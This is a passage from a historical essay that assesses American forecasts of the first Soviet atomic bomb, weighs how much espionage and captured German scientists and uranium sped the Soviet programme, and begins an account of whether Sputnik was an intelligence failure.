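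It would be stronger evidence of contempt for the Soviets if the analysts had doubted signs of Soviet success more than signs of failure, but the record is mixed. In 1948 they passed on to Truman a report that slow progress had worried Stalin, while the calcium order never persuaded them that the Soviets could fuel two large reactors. But they also raised their estimate of Soviet uranium that summer, and a year later they took seriously the signs of a heavy-water programme and a plutonium plant. Analysts who simply despised the Soviets would have dismissed those signs too.

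The most useful document would be a 1947 working paper explaining why the Soviets would order far more calcium than their estimated uranium supply required. If the analysts blamed Soviet disorganisation, Houghton is right about contempt. If they cited only their trust in the geological surveys, they could have made the same mistake about any country.

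## Whether those who respected Soviet scientists forecast better

If contempt for Soviet science made the American forecasts late, people who admired Soviet scientists should have given earlier and more accurate dates, and to some extent they did. In 1945 and 1946 several American scientists forecast a Soviet bomb in three to six years, and they missed by far less than Groves or the CIA. But in 1948 Arthur Compton and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who knew the field as well as anyone, still expected a long wait. Senator Arthur Vandenberg, who was not a scientist, did about as well as the physicists.

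### The forecasts in calendar years

On 11 June 1945, two months before Hiroshima, a committee of seven scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, chaired by the Nobel laureate James Franck, sent a warning to Stimson, the secretary of war. They wrote that the Soviets had known the basic facts of nuclear power by 1940 and could retrace the American steps "within a few years", however hard the Americans tried to hide them. Houghton adds that they gave the Soviets three or four years at most to build a bomb, but that is his paraphrase, and the "at most" may be his too. Four years would have ended in June 1949 if counted from the day they wrote, or in August 1949, the month of the first Soviet atomic test, Joe-1, if counted from the first use of the bomb.

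Others gave their forecasts in public. Irving Langmuir, a Nobel-winning chemist, told a Senate committee that the Soviets would need three years to build an atomic bomb. Harrison Brown, a geochemist who had isolated plutonium for the Manhattan Project, warned in a book that in three years the United States "may not stand alone". The physicist Leo Szilard told a House committee that it might take the Soviets six years, and the physicists Frederick Seitz and Hans Bethe wrote that it would take five. Vandenberg, the senior Republican who supported Truman's foreign policy, made two different guesses within five months.

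The table measures each error from 29 August 1949.

| Forecaster | When | Forecast | Calendar date | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franck committee | June 1945 | Three or four years | June 1948 to June 1949 | 3 to 15 months early |
| Szilard | October 1945 | Six years | October 1951 | 26 months late |
| Langmuir | November 1945 | Three years | November 1948 | 9 months early |
| Vandenberg | December 1945 | "Perhaps two years" | December 1947 | 21 months early |
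| Brown | Early 1946 | Three years | Early 1949 | About 6 months early |
| Vandenberg | April 1946 | Probably no more than five years | April 1951 | 20 months late, if he meant it as a date |
| Seitz and Bethe | 1946 | Five years | About 1951 | About 2 years late |
| Oppenheimer | April 1948 | Not "for a long time to come" | None | The test came 16 months later |
| Compton | May 1948 | At least four years | 1952 or later | At least 32 months late |
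| British Joint Intelligence Committee | July 1948 | By January 1951 | January 1951 | 16 months late |
| William Laurence, journalist | November 1948 | About four years | November 1952 | 38 months late |
| *For comparison:* ORE | July 1948 | Most probable date | Mid-1953 | 46 months late |
| *For comparison:* Groves | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years, if the Soviets worked in secret | 1960 to 1965 | 11 to 16 years late |

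Gordin writes that even the lower forecasts overestimated the time the Soviets would need. Szilard did overestimate it, as did Seitz and Bethe, but Langmuir, Brown and the Franck committee, whom Gordin leaves out of his essay, did not. Neither did Vandenberg in his first guess, which Gordin quotes. Of the seven forecasts from 1945 and 1946 at the top of the table, four were too early and three too late, which is roughly what one would expect from forecasters with no strong lean either way.

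Some of the accuracy was luck. The midpoint of Vandenberg's two guesses is 13 August 1949, sixteen days before the test, which is closer than he could plausibly have known. The three-year forecasts also implied a remarkable pace, since by Gordin's count the Manhattan Project took three and a half years and no country has built a bomb faster since. Langmuir and Brown came close partly because the Soviets had already started work during the war.

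The scientists' forecasts available to historians may also be a flattering selection. Houghton takes Langmuir's from an article that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* printed in October 1949, a month after Truman announced the Soviet test. Eugene Rabinowitch, one of the magazine's founders, had sat on the Franck committee, and its editors had reason to remember the scientists who had been right. *Time* reported that Harold Urey, another Nobel laureate, told reporters after the announcement, "We were never so sorry in our lives that we were so right." The Federation of American Scientists, which lobbied for many of the same people, was more candid and admitted in *USSR and the Bomb*, in October 1949, that nearly everyone, itself included, had first taken the news as confirming what they already thought.

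### The British and the air force

The British date looks much better than the CIA's from the same month, but the two may not be comparable. Steury reports that the Joint Intelligence Committee forecast a bomb "by January 1951" without saying whether this was its earliest date or its likeliest. The British were two and a half years ahead of the CIA if it was the likeliest, but about six months behind if it was the earliest, since the CIA's earliest date was mid-1950. Either way, the committee based its forecast mainly on uranium, so the date shows little about what it thought of Soviet physicists.

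According to Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon*, a short summary of Gordin's book on the subject, the American air force was the one institution that got the date right. The summary does not give the air force's date, and the claim is hard to reconcile with the chart in the air force's own detection centre, which showed 1953 as the most likely date on the weekend of the first alerts. Perhaps different air force offices disagreed.

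Gordin explains the air force's shorter forecast by its own interests rather than by respect for Soviet science. The air force would deliver America's atomic bombs, so an early Soviet bomb made the service more important. The navy, which may have feared that atomic weapons would make it obsolete, preferred a later date. Each could find evidence for the date that suited it, so a forecast could be right for reasons that had little to do with the Soviets.

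### Ioffe's and Rutherford's pupils

The physicists who thought well of Soviet science had better grounds for their opinion than most Americans, because they had met Soviet scientists. Before the war, young physicists from many countries trained in the same few European laboratories. Abram Ioffe worked in Germany under Wilhelm Röntgen, the discoverer of X-rays, then went home and founded the Leningrad institute that trained a generation of Soviet atomic physicists. In 1932 he put 29-year-old Igor Kurchatov, who later led the bomb project, in charge of the institute's nuclear work. Houghton writes that by 1934 Kurchatov had built the only working cyclotron, a particle accelerator, outside Berkeley, California.

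Other Soviet physicists had trained at Cambridge under Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus. Yuly Khariton took his doctorate there in 1927. Peter Kapitza stayed for more than ten years, became a Fellow of the Royal Society and later equipped his own institute in Moscow with apparatus that Rutherford provided. Lev Landau had worked in Germany with Edward Teller and Rudolf Peierls, who both later worked on the Manhattan Project. In 1940 Georgy Flerov discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split without being struck by a neutron, a result that any nuclear physicist would have noticed.

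All this was good evidence that the Soviets could do the physics, but much weaker evidence that they could run a reactor the size of Hanford's, which nobody learned to do in Rutherford's laboratory. Groves's doubts were about Soviet industry, so he could have accepted all of this evidence and still held them.

For most of the forecasters there is also no separate record of what they thought of Soviet scientists. Langmuir gave three years, but his forecast is the only evidence that he admired them, so explaining the forecast by his admiration would be circular. The Franck committee and an article in the February 1946 *Bulletin* are better cases, because each gave an opinion of Soviet scientists along with a forecast. The article conceded that the Soviets had no "array of great leaders" in atomic physics to match the American one, but said that they had enough good people to build a bomb unaided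 "within a few years".

### Compton, Oppenheimer and the people with the secrets

Oppenheimer knew Kapitza well and, according to Houghton, ranked him among the best physicists in the world. In October 1945 he forwarded the Los Alamos scientists' warning of an early Soviet bomb. Yet in an April 1948 letter he wrote that he thought the Soviet Union would not have one "for a long time to come". He called this "a bad guess" when the letter was read back to him at his 1954 security hearing.

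Compton had directed the Metallurgical Laboratory, where the Franck committee worked and the first reactor ran. A few weeks after Oppenheimer's letter, he told a reporter that the Soviets would need at least four years, and added, "I won't be surprised if they don't get it before 1970." Probably neither man thought Soviet physicists incompetent, so respect for Soviet science was evidently not enough to produce an early forecast.

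Gordin explains the differences between forecasts by access to secrets, with people who knew more tending to forecast later dates. Groves knew the most, including that the American and British uranium trust held 97 per cent of the world's known supply. This was true but misleading, because so much uranium was still undiscovered. Forecasters who had never heard of the trust could not be misled by it. Compton and Oppenheimer had access to other parts of the secret, which Gordin thinks might explain their late forecasts.

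Some forecasts don't fit his pattern. Brown, Bethe and the members of the Franck committee had all worked on the Manhattan Project but gave early dates. Laurence, a journalist who had flown on the Nagasaki mission, knew less than Compton but gave the same year, 1952.

The forecasts got worse as the first Soviet atomic test approached, and when a forecast was made is a better guide to its error than the forecaster's access to secrets or respect for Soviet scientists. Apart from Groves, the people in the table who forecast in 1945 or 1946 missed by little more than two years at most. Those who forecast in 1948, except the British, missed by more than two and a half years. ORE's dates had drifted in the same way.

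### Five years from now

Gordin argues that "five years" slowly came to mean five years from the present, so people who said it in 1945 would say it again in 1947 and 1949. The number sounded reliable because so many clever people gave it, although their reasons differed and sometimes conflicted.

Two people in the table did move their dates back within months. Szilard was a member of the Franck committee, which gave the Soviets until mid-1949, but four months later he told Congress October 1951. Vandenberg added more than three years to his date in less than five months. The CIA did not move its dates, although Gordin uses it as an example of a forecaster that did. He points out that its earliest date of 1950 was five years after Hiroshima and its probable date of 1953 was five years after the forecast. But in September 1949 the CIA still said mid-1953, which was by then less than four years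 away.

The slip in predicted dates is clearer across the whole group. In 1945 and 1946, people thought a Soviet bomb was two to six years away. In 1948, Compton, Laurence and the CIA thought it was still four or five years away, as though the Soviets had made almost no progress in between.

It was reasonable to move the forecast date somewhat later as time passed without a Soviet bomb. Suppose that in October 1945 someone thought every date from the start of 1948 to the end of 1952 equally likely. The average date would be mid-1950, nearly five years away. By mid-1948, with no bomb yet, the earliest dates would drop out and the average would move to about October 1950, little more than two years away. The forecasters of 1948 moved the date much further, probably because they had no news from the Soviet Union and took this to mean that little was happening there.

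### What "having the bomb" meant

Forecasters also failed to define "having the bomb", which Gordin calls the problem of specification. It could mean knowing how to make a bomb, running a reactor, exploding a test device, or owning a stockpile and the aircraft to deliver it to America. The Soviets started a reactor in December 1946 and tested a bomb in August 1949, so two people could have given dates almost three years apart and both been right.

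In his first guess, Vandenberg wrote that Russia could "work out this atom science in perhaps two years", meaning by December 1947. That was 21 months too early as a forecast of a bomb test, but about a year too late as a forecast about the science, because Kurchatov's reactor was already running by that date. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, used the same ambiguity between the science and the bomb in November 1947, when he said the secret of the bomb had "long ceased to be a secret". This was more or less true of the physics, but his country was still almost two years from a bomb.

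Vagueness does not excuse the worst forecasts, however. The CIA's paper of September 1948 referred explicitly to the date by which the Soviets "will have exploded their first test bomb".

Gordin's last objection is that the physicists treated the physics as the secret of the bomb and left out uranium and industry. He argues that their forecasts of a short wait were nearly right only because Stalin could speed up the uranium and industrial work by force.

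This may be fair to some of them, but not to Seitz and Bethe, the only physicists whose method he describes. For each country, from Russia and France to Argentina and Switzerland, they considered its incentive, the quality of its scientists and technology, its starting point and its access to uranium. The writer in the February 1946 *Bulletin* also considered Soviet industry and judged it strong enough. They seem to have weighed the same factors as Groves but rated the Soviet Union's chances higher. That gives Houghton's view only limited support, since Seitz and Bethe's date was still about two years too late.

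### American estimates of other countries' bombs

The Soviet bomb is one case, so it cannot show whether American analysts usually underestimate their rivals. Since the late 1950s, these analysts have tried to predict which other countries would get nuclear weapons, and scholars have checked those predictions in at least four ways.

*Misunderestimation* (2006), the conference version of Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount's 2014 article "Misestimation", covers the intelligence on 16 of about 25 states that seem to have tried to build the bomb. Schneider's *Predicting nuclear weapons proliferation* (2020) compares 12 declassified American surveys of the whole world with what countries went on to do. Alex Bollfrass, writing for Good Authority, described his comparison of American, British and German estimates during the Cold War. Nicholas Miller's *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021),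 the latest of the four studies, examines judgments about whether particular countries intended to get the bomb. Its online appendix lists 199 judgments that were definite enough to test and 54 that were too vague.

| Study | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Misunderestimation* | Not limited to one period | Overestimates much more frequent than underestimates or correct estimates |
| Schneider | 1957 to 1991 | Eight surveys predicted far too many nuclear states, three slightly too few, one neither |
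| Bollfrass | Cold War | American and British estimates right well over 90 per cent of the time; since the 1960s, ten underestimates for every overestimate |
| Miller | 1957 to 1966 | 78 per cent right; 26 false alarms and 17 misses |

The studies disagree partly because they asked different questions. Schneider asked how many countries would get or seek the bomb. Bollfrass included judgments about what countries had already done, which are often easier, and this may explain his high success rate. But Montgomery and Mount also studied the progress of real programmes, and they found mostly overestimates, while Bollfrass found mostly underestimates. They may have counted by country while he counted by estimate, which would give a few countries with many bad estimates more weight in his total. The published summaries do not show whether this explains the difference.

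The direction of the errors also changed over time. By Miller's figures, analysts made 18 false alarms and four misses in 1957 and 1958, and fewer than half of their judgments were right. From 1960 to 1966 they made eight false alarms and 13 misses, and about 87 per cent of their judgments were right. He credits the analysts with learning from their early failures. Schneider likewise found that three of the five surveys from the 1960s slightly underestimated the spread of the bomb, and that the analysts overestimated it again in the mid-1970s.

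Schneider blames the overestimates on a lack of evidence about intentions. When analysts did not know whether a government wanted the bomb, they assumed that it would build one if it could. An internal review in 1985 reached a similar conclusion, criticizing "straight-line projections" from a country's technical progress. In the 1940s, by contrast, the Americans knew that Stalin wanted a bomb but not how far he had got, so the later overestimates are not a good guide to the Soviet case.

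In the 1950s American analysts repeatedly and wrongly expected Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and West Germany to seek the bomb. Bollfrass's examples of underestimates include Pakistan and North Korea. These mistakes may not be the condescension error on a world scale, with Americans overrating rich countries and underrating poor ones, because the two groups differed in other ways. The first had visibly advanced industries but governments that decided against a bomb, while Pakistan and North Korea openly wanted one and the Americans misjudged their ability to build it. Iraq does not fit the pattern either, since the Americans greatly exaggerated its weapons programmes in 2003. Montgomery and Mount found that cultural biases contributed to the errors but that policy was the main cause.

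Underestimation is therefore the exception when analysts predict which countries will choose to build a bomb. It may be more common when they predict how soon a secretive country that has already chosen will succeed, as they had to for the Soviet Union, but the two studies closest to that question disagree. Analysts can get the timing right even for such a country, as in 1964, when the Americans announced China's first test a few weeks before it happened. By then their satellites were photographing Chinese nuclear sites, which probably helped more than any change in their opinion of Chinese physicists.

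## How much of the Soviet success was borrowed

In October 1949 Senator Edwin Johnson doubted that the Soviets had built their bomb without help, and he was soon proved partly right. Early in 1950 the British arrested Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, for spying. The congressional atomic energy committee judged that he had done more damage than any other spy in history, according to Time's *Worse Than Murder*. People who thought little of Soviet science could now keep their opinion and explain the first Soviet test, Joe-1, as an American bomb built with the help of some captured Germans.

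A good deal of the Soviet success with the atomic bomb was borrowed. Goncharov, a Russian weapons physicist, writes that the first Soviet bomb duplicated the one dropped on Nagasaki. Some people on the project joked that its Russian initials, RDS, stood for "Russia does it herself", which Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *First Soviet nuclear test* (2017) calls rather ironic for a copy. The Moscow Times' *The Slaves Who Built the Soviet Atomic Bomb* describes the first Soviet reactor as a near-copy too. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* recounts that when some former Soviet intelligence officers claimed credit for the bomb in the 1990s, the incensed scientists published the secret record in reply. Khariton and Smirnov reject the officers' claim outright in *The Khariton version*, but Yuly Khariton was the bomb's chief designer and had as much at stake as the spies did.

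The CIA's most probable date for the first Soviet atomic bomb, mid-1953, was 46 months too late. Borrowing could explain the whole error only if it saved the Soviets nearly four years.

### Hiroshima and the Smyth Report

Before Hiroshima the Soviet project was small. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, the historian who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb*, estimates that it had about 1,000 people or fewer in early 1945. That May, Igor Kurchatov and Lavrentiy Beria, the security chief who oversaw the project, asked Stalin for about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. On 20 August, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb the country's first priority. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on it in one way or another.

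Stalin had known about the American project for years, but speakers at a conference in Dubna, reported in Physics Today (1996), thought that he grasped the bomb's political importance only when he saw what it had done to Hiroshima. Knowing that a bomb works may therefore have been the most valuable help the Soviets received. Nobody can estimate how many months it saved, because without Hiroshima there might have been no crash programme to speed up. This knowledge was also public, so American forecasters had no excuse for leaving it out.

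The American government published an official account of the Manhattan Project, by the physicist Henry Smyth, within days of Hiroshima. The Soviets printed 30,000 copies of the Smyth Report in 1946 and sold them for five rubles each, according to Chernyshev (2025), a historical review from the laboratory at Sarov where the Soviets designed their bomb. The country's main institutes had only about 140 nuclear physicists at the end of 1945, so most of the copies must have gone to engineers, students and others.

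The Smyth Report may have been useful mainly because anyone could read it. Kurchatov kept the spies' reports in his desk and showed them to very few people, and colleagues who did not know about them admired his scientific intuition. The hobbyist site Sonicbomb says the Smyth Report showed Soviet scientists which approaches were not worth pursuing. This is plausible, but there does not seem to be a serious estimate of how much time the report saved.

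### What Fuchs and the other spies supplied

The first important document the spies obtained was a British report of July 1941, which concluded that a bomb needed only about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium. It reached Moscow that October, when the Germans were advancing on the city. Nobody acted on it, partly because Beria suspected a trap. Kurchatov saw it about a year later and reported that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought. In a 1943 letter quoted by the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), he wrote that the stolen material let them "bypass many very labor-intensive phases" of the work.

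Fuchs's most valuable contributions came from Los Alamos. He gave the Soviets a detailed description of the Nagasaki bomb, and he warned them that plutonium fissions spontaneously, which rules out the simple gun mechanism. Holloway says the warning was completely new to them, because they had no plutonium to test. Without the warning, they might have discovered the problem only after their first reactor started at the end of 1946, and begun work on implosion a year or more later than they did.

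Most people who have put a figure on the saving give one or two years:

- Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said in November 1950 that Fuchs had speeded up the Soviet bomb by between one and two years, in a report preserved as Papers Past's *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*.
- The physicist Georgy Flerov, who had worked on the Soviet bomb, told an interviewer that the spies had saved "maybe one or two years at most", as Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017) relates.
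- Burr, citing Holloway, says a year or two.
- History Today cites a recent estimate of six months to two years for Fuchs alone.

Dean and Flerov had reasons to skew their estimates in opposite directions, so their agreement makes the figure more credible. But all the estimates are judgments rather than measurements, and later writers may have repeated earlier ones, as people did with the "five years" estimate before the Soviet test.

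### Riehl and the uranium from Germany

Nikolaus Riehl, who headed the uranium group at Elektrostal, contributed more to the first Soviet bomb than any other German. Stalin's government made him a Hero of Socialist Labour after the first Soviet test, Joe-1, and he was the only German to receive the title. In about 1956, after most of the German specialists had gone home, the CIA's *Contributions of German Scientists to the Soviet Atomic Energy Program* estimated that the Elektrostal group had probably sped up uranium metal production by 6 to 12 months.

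The CIA's paper says that the Germans "greatly accelerated" every part of Soviet atomic research, but gives no other measure of the time saved. It also says that the Soviets had parallel groups, one mixed and one all-Soviet, work on the same problems. The Germans' results went to the all-Soviet group, which seldom sent anything back. Much of the other German work, such as better barriers for separating uranium by gas diffusion, was for plants that produced nothing in time for Joe-1. Oleynikov (2000), in *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project*, concludes that the Soviets could have built a bomb without the Germans but certainly got one sooner because of them.

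The Soviets also took uranium. In the spring of 1945, Khariton and another physicist, Isaak Kikoin, found about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in the German town of Neustadt. Soviet mines produced only 7 tons of uranium in concentrates that year. The first reactor, F-1, held about 35 tons of uranium metal and 13 tons of dioxide, so the find contained more than enough uranium to fill it. Khariton told Holloway that Kurchatov reckoned it had saved a year. Chernyshev reports that Kurchatov said "several years", which is hard to believe because the mines of Saxony were supplying Soviet plants soon afterwards.

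| Help | What it supplied | Estimated saving | Did American forecasters know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima | Proof that a bomb works | No figure | Yes |
| Smyth Report | An outline of the methods that had worked | No figure | Yes |
| Fuchs and other spies | The warning about plutonium and a bomb design | Six months to two years | Not about Fuchs |
| Riehl's group | A process for making uranium metal | Six to twelve months | Yes, from 1945 |
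| Seized uranium | Fuel for the first reactor | About a year | They credited the Soviets with 514 tons of oxide in 1947 |

The highest figures in the table add up to 48 months. Without help, the Soviets would then have had a bomb in August 1953, almost exactly when the CIA expected it. If those figures are right, the analysts' only mistake was underestimating how much help the Soviets had.

The savings should not be added together. Without the German uranium, F-1 would have started about a year late, but Soviet chemists could have used that year to work out how to make the metal without Riehl. Designers and reactor builders also worked at the same time, so a delay to one group would have delayed the test only if the other group was ready first. The total saving was probably closer to two years than to four. A two-year delay would have put the Soviet test in about August 1951, within the range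 of 1950 to 1953 that ORE gave in 1946 and almost two years before the CIA's later date.

### What spies could not supply

Britain's experience shows that knowing how to build a bomb was not enough to build one quickly. British scientists, including Fuchs, worked openly at Los Alamos. Fuchs returned to England in 1946 to work on the British programme, so Britain had everything he gave the Soviets and a good deal more. It tested its first bomb in October 1952, three years after Joe-1. Chernyshev quotes Henry Tizard, a leading British scientific adviser: "We knew everything in 1945, but we completed it in 1952." Britain finished later because it was less desperate than Stalin, spent less and was prepared to build less.

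The Soviets had the design of the American bomb from the start, but they still missed their own deadline by about two years. Their 1945 plan called for a test in 1947, and Beria had to tell Stalin that they would miss it. Flerov told his interviewer that the Soviets had to make the explosives, the reactors and the plutonium themselves.

**Ore.** In August 1945 the Soviet leaders did not know where they would get enough uranium, so they sent out prospectors and even recruited mountain climbers. In 1946 they found that the deposits in the Soviet zone of Germany were very large. Holloway's figures for 1951 cover 600,000 people. About half were looking for uranium or mining it, including some 200,000 in Eastern Europe. By 1949 the Soviets had accumulated a quarter as much uranium as the Americans, 73 per cent of it from Germany and Czechoslovakia. They did take most of their ore from other countries,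 but they got it by occupying those countries and mining there rather than by copying anyone.

The first production reactor, in the Urals, held 150 tons of uranium and more than 1,000 tons of very pure graphite, which Soviet industry had to learn to make. According to Chernyshev, 45,000 people built the plutonium complex with very little machinery, about as quickly as the Americans had built theirs. Hundreds of workers there later received heavy doses of radiation.

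The Soviet chemical plant that extracted plutonium began work in December 1948, using a process from the Radium Institute in Leningrad. Uranium enrichment took longer. The Soviets decided to build a gas diffusion plant in December 1945, and it produced its first enriched uranium, at 75 per cent purity, in November 1949. That timing was roughly what Rafferty of Union Carbide had expected in 1945 if the Soviets had the American secrets.

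**Trained staff.** Besides the 140 nuclear physicists, the Soviets had just over 100 radiochemists at the end of 1945. New university departments supplied 760 specialists in 1949 and 1,200 in 1950. The older physicists were good enough to use what the spies sent. Before the German invasion, Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich had calculated that a bomb might need only 10 kilograms of uranium-235, working from the same published paper that had started the British on the problem. Khariton's laboratory later had a stolen design, but still set off more than 100 tons of explosives to check that it worked.

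Chernyshev says in his summary that the country did all this "without any assistance", but his own text does not support this. He calls intelligence "paramount" until 1945 and says the Soviets' own work mattered most from 1946 to 1949. That division seems about right for the design. Workers made the bomb's plutonium hemispheres in August 1949, and the test took place on the 29th. The design was evidently ready before the plutonium was, so a somewhat slower design team might not have delayed the test much.

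### From a copy to a Soviet design

The usual story is that Beria ordered the copying, and Nuclear Weapon Archive says that the bomb was an exact copy of the American one at his insistence. Khariton told Holloway that he and Kurchatov chose to copy because they were under pressure to finish quickly, and Holloway doubts that the copy was exact. The two explanations for the copying could both be true. Beria did not trust his scientists, so a design that had already worked was the safe choice for them. After the test, he drove over to a physicist who had watched an American explosion in 1946 and asked whether this one had looked the same.

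The Soviets soon stopped copying the American design. Lobner, in *CIA's 1950 Nuclear Security Assessments After the Soviet's First Nuclear Test*, dates the next two Soviet tests to 24 September and 18 October 1951. The military history site Weapons and Warfare describes a 1951 bomb that weighed half as much as the Nagasaki design and was twice as powerful.

On 12 August 1953 the Soviets tested a thermonuclear device, which gets energy from fusing light atoms as well as splitting heavy ones. The United States had tested its first only nine months earlier. But the two devices were of different types, which makes the Soviet achievement look smaller in one way and larger in another.

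The physicist Andrei Sakharov had thought of the Soviet device, called the layer cake, in the autumn of 1948. An atomic bomb sat at the centre, surrounded by layers of fusion fuel and ordinary uranium, with conventional explosives on the outside to squeeze it all. The atomic explosion made the fuel fuse, and the fusion released fast neutrons that split the ordinary uranium. Splitting this uranium produced most of the energy. The explosives could squeeze only a limited amount of material, so designers could not keep making the device bigger.

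A two-stage hydrogen bomb keeps the fusion fuel in a separate package. Radiation from an atomic bomb compresses the package far harder than conventional explosives could, and designers can enlarge the package to get almost any yield they want. The American device of November 1952 worked this way and yielded about 10 megatons. The Soviet layer cake, tested nine months later, used a different design and yielded 0.4 megatons, well short of the 1 megaton that Stalin's government had ordered. The Soviets first tested a two-stage bomb in November 1955, three years after the Americans, compared with a four-year gap for the atomic bomb.

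The layer cake, however, was mostly Soviet work. In 1948 Fuchs sent Moscow an early American idea for a hydrogen bomb, and the Soviets put two groups to work. Zeldovich's group saw the stolen design and Sakharov's did not. The stolen design was a dead end, which the Americans also abandoned, while Sakharov's group produced a working weapon. The groups were not completely separate, since Sakharov got his idea while checking the other group's calculations, and in 1949 his group received some useful measurements from intelligence, with the source removed. Holloway thinks that the Soviets also found the two-stage principle themselves. In November 1955 their leading scientists wrote that they did not know whether the Americans had the idea, but that the size of the American explosions suggested they did.

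The Wilson Center writes that the timing of the 1953 Soviet test shocked the United States, as the timing of the 1949 test had. By then, Fuchs had been in prison for more than three years. The Wilson Center blames scarce and outdated intelligence, but the surprise alone is not enough to establish whether that was the cause or whether Americans were still underrating Soviet scientists.

### Why copying means an earlier date

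Before 1949, Groves and DuPont's Read had both argued that even the blueprints would not help the Soviets much. After Fuchs's arrest, the blueprints became the explanation for the Soviets' early success. Either view could be right, but not both. Rafferty had been more consistent, since he estimated that the Soviets would need ten years unaided and at least three with the secrets.

His two figures show that copying is a reason to expect a rival to succeed sooner, because a copier can skip the failed experiments and commit to building plants before proving that they will work. "They only copy" supports a late date only if we also assume that the rival will find nothing to copy or cannot build what it has copied. The Soviet Union did find something to copy in the 1940s, and the claim that it could not build what it had copied needs separate evidence about factories and ore.

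Even without knowing which spy had taken what, the CIA's analysts could have allowed for the possibility that the Soviets would save time by stealing. A Soviet defector in Canada had revealed atomic spying in 1945, and Fuchs's name was in a notebook among the papers. The analysts could fairly say that they had not known about Fuchs, since a memorandum by the American codebreaking agency, AFSA (1950), records that the FBI and British intelligence identified him in August 1949, the month of the test. But they did know about Riehl's team, which Lowenhaupt says had volunteered.

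The people who dismissed Joe-1 as a copy had a point about Soviet originality. Building a four-year-old design showed that the country could organise a huge industrial effort, but not that it could develop a new technology first. Better evidence of originality in atomic work came in 1958, when the Soviets started up a plant that enriched uranium in spinning centrifuges, which use 10 to 20 times less energy than gas diffusion. Chernyshev says that the Americans had not kept up this line of work. Even here the Soviets had foreign help, since Max Steenbeck, one of the captured Germans, had pioneered this type of centrifuge.

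## Whether Sputnik was an intelligence failure

The CIA had been telling the White House for months that the Soviets could launch a satellite in 1957 when they put Sputnik into orbit on 4 October. In 1949, by contrast, the Soviets had tested their first atomic bomb almost four years before the date the CIA thought most probable. Many Americans nevertheless concluded after Sputnik that their government had again failed to see what the Soviets were doing. The satellite was an aluminium sphere 22 inches across that weighed about 185 pounds, circled the earth roughly every 100 minutes and sent out a radio beep. People who dismissed the Soviet bomb as a copy could not say the same of Sputnik, because there was no American satellite to copy.

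### "Asleep at the switch"

The furor took several days to build, according to American Spacecraft's *One Small Ball in the Air*. When President Eisenhower met the press on 9 October, the first questioner said that Russia had launched a satellite and claimed to have fired an intercontinental missile, "none of which this country has done". In early November newspapers reported that Herbert Scoville, who ran the CIA's Office of Scientific Intelligence (OSI), had said a few hours before the launch that the announcement of a Soviet satellite at any time "wouldn't surprise us". One newspaper mocked this as "foresight". Representative William Minshall of Ohio, a Republican like Eisenhower, said the CIA had been "asleep at the switch".

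Ryan and Keeley (2017), in *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, reply that inside the government there was "no surprise and no intelligence failure". They are not neutral, since Amy Ryan was a CIA analyst and Gary Keeley was a member of the agency's history staff (Code and Dagger, *CIA to Release New Sputnik Documents*, 2017). Their article first appeared in the classified edition of the CIA's journal, and the agency published it alongside a release of its documents.

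The Space Review's *The spooks and the Sputniks*, written outside the agency, agrees that Sputnik "was not a strategic surprise" and lists the CIA's later mistakes more readily. But outside writers depend largely on papers that the CIA has chosen to release. The wording of the estimates is better evidence, because nobody could improve it after the launch.

### What the analysts forecast

A rocket that can carry a warhead to another continent can, with some changes, put a satellite into orbit. The satellite needs a small, long-lasting power supply but doesn't have to survive re-entry. Analysts who could follow Soviet missile work could therefore estimate when a satellite would be possible. By 1957 they could follow it fairly well. From about 1953 they had good evidence about the test range at Kapustin Yar, near Stalingrad, where the Soviets fired at least 300 missiles between then and the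 end of 1957. Analysts in 1949 had no comparable evidence about the Soviet bomb.

The table gives the main forecasts. A National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) is a formal judgment agreed among the American intelligence agencies.

| Date | Source | Judgment on timing | Compared with 4 October 1957 |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1954 | Richard Bissell, special assistant to the CIA's director | A small satellite "almost certainly feasible" within three years | Ten days after the three years ended |
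| December 1955 | NIE | The Soviets could have a simple satellite by 1958 | Consistent |
| January 1956 | OSI | Late 1956 or early 1957, if they spared no cost or effort | At least six months later |
| October 1956 | Scoville | Capable in early 1957 | At least six months later |
| March 1957 | NIE | Capable in 1957 | Consistent |
| 5 July 1957 | Allen Dulles, the CIA's director | Too little evidence to name a probable date | No date to compare |
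| 17 July 1957 | CIA report of a Soviet scientist's remark | "This September or October" | Right |
| 30 September 1957 | CIA report from a conference in Washington | Satellite "still undergoing tests" | Four days before the launch |

The 1956 forecasts were somewhat too early. The type of rocket that carried Sputnik did not fly successfully until 21 August 1957, so the Soviets could not have launched a satellite in the first half of that year. Sputnik came more than six months after OSI's earliest possible date. The atomic estimates had erred in the other direction, as the Soviet bomb came ten months before the CIA's earliest possible date.

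The last report in the table was misleading. A Soviet scientist had told the Washington conference that he would not discuss the satellite because tests were still under way, which suggested that a launch was some time off. The Soviets launched it on the conference's final day. Earlier, in April 1956, Leonid Sedov, whom the CIA regarded as the programme's leading scientist, had said the satellites might not be ready during the research year for which they were planned. The analysts could not decide whether he was admitting to difficulties or trying to persuade the Americans to slow down.

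Some later accounts make the record look better than it was. On its website, the CIA says that OSI reported in June 1957 that a launch was "imminent". OSI did publish an article that month titled "Soviet Preparations for Early Launching of an Earth Satellite", but its text was cautious, and a week later Dulles told the Pentagon that his analysts did not think the evidence supported a probable date.

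Dulles's own account was muddled. According to the minutes of the National Security Council (1957) for 10 October, he said the launch was no surprise because the agencies had judged the Soviets capable of one "any time after November 1957", but Sputnik was launched a month before that. He or the note-taker probably confused the date of an estimate with its contents, since the surviving papers all give earlier dates.

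### Strategic and tactical warning

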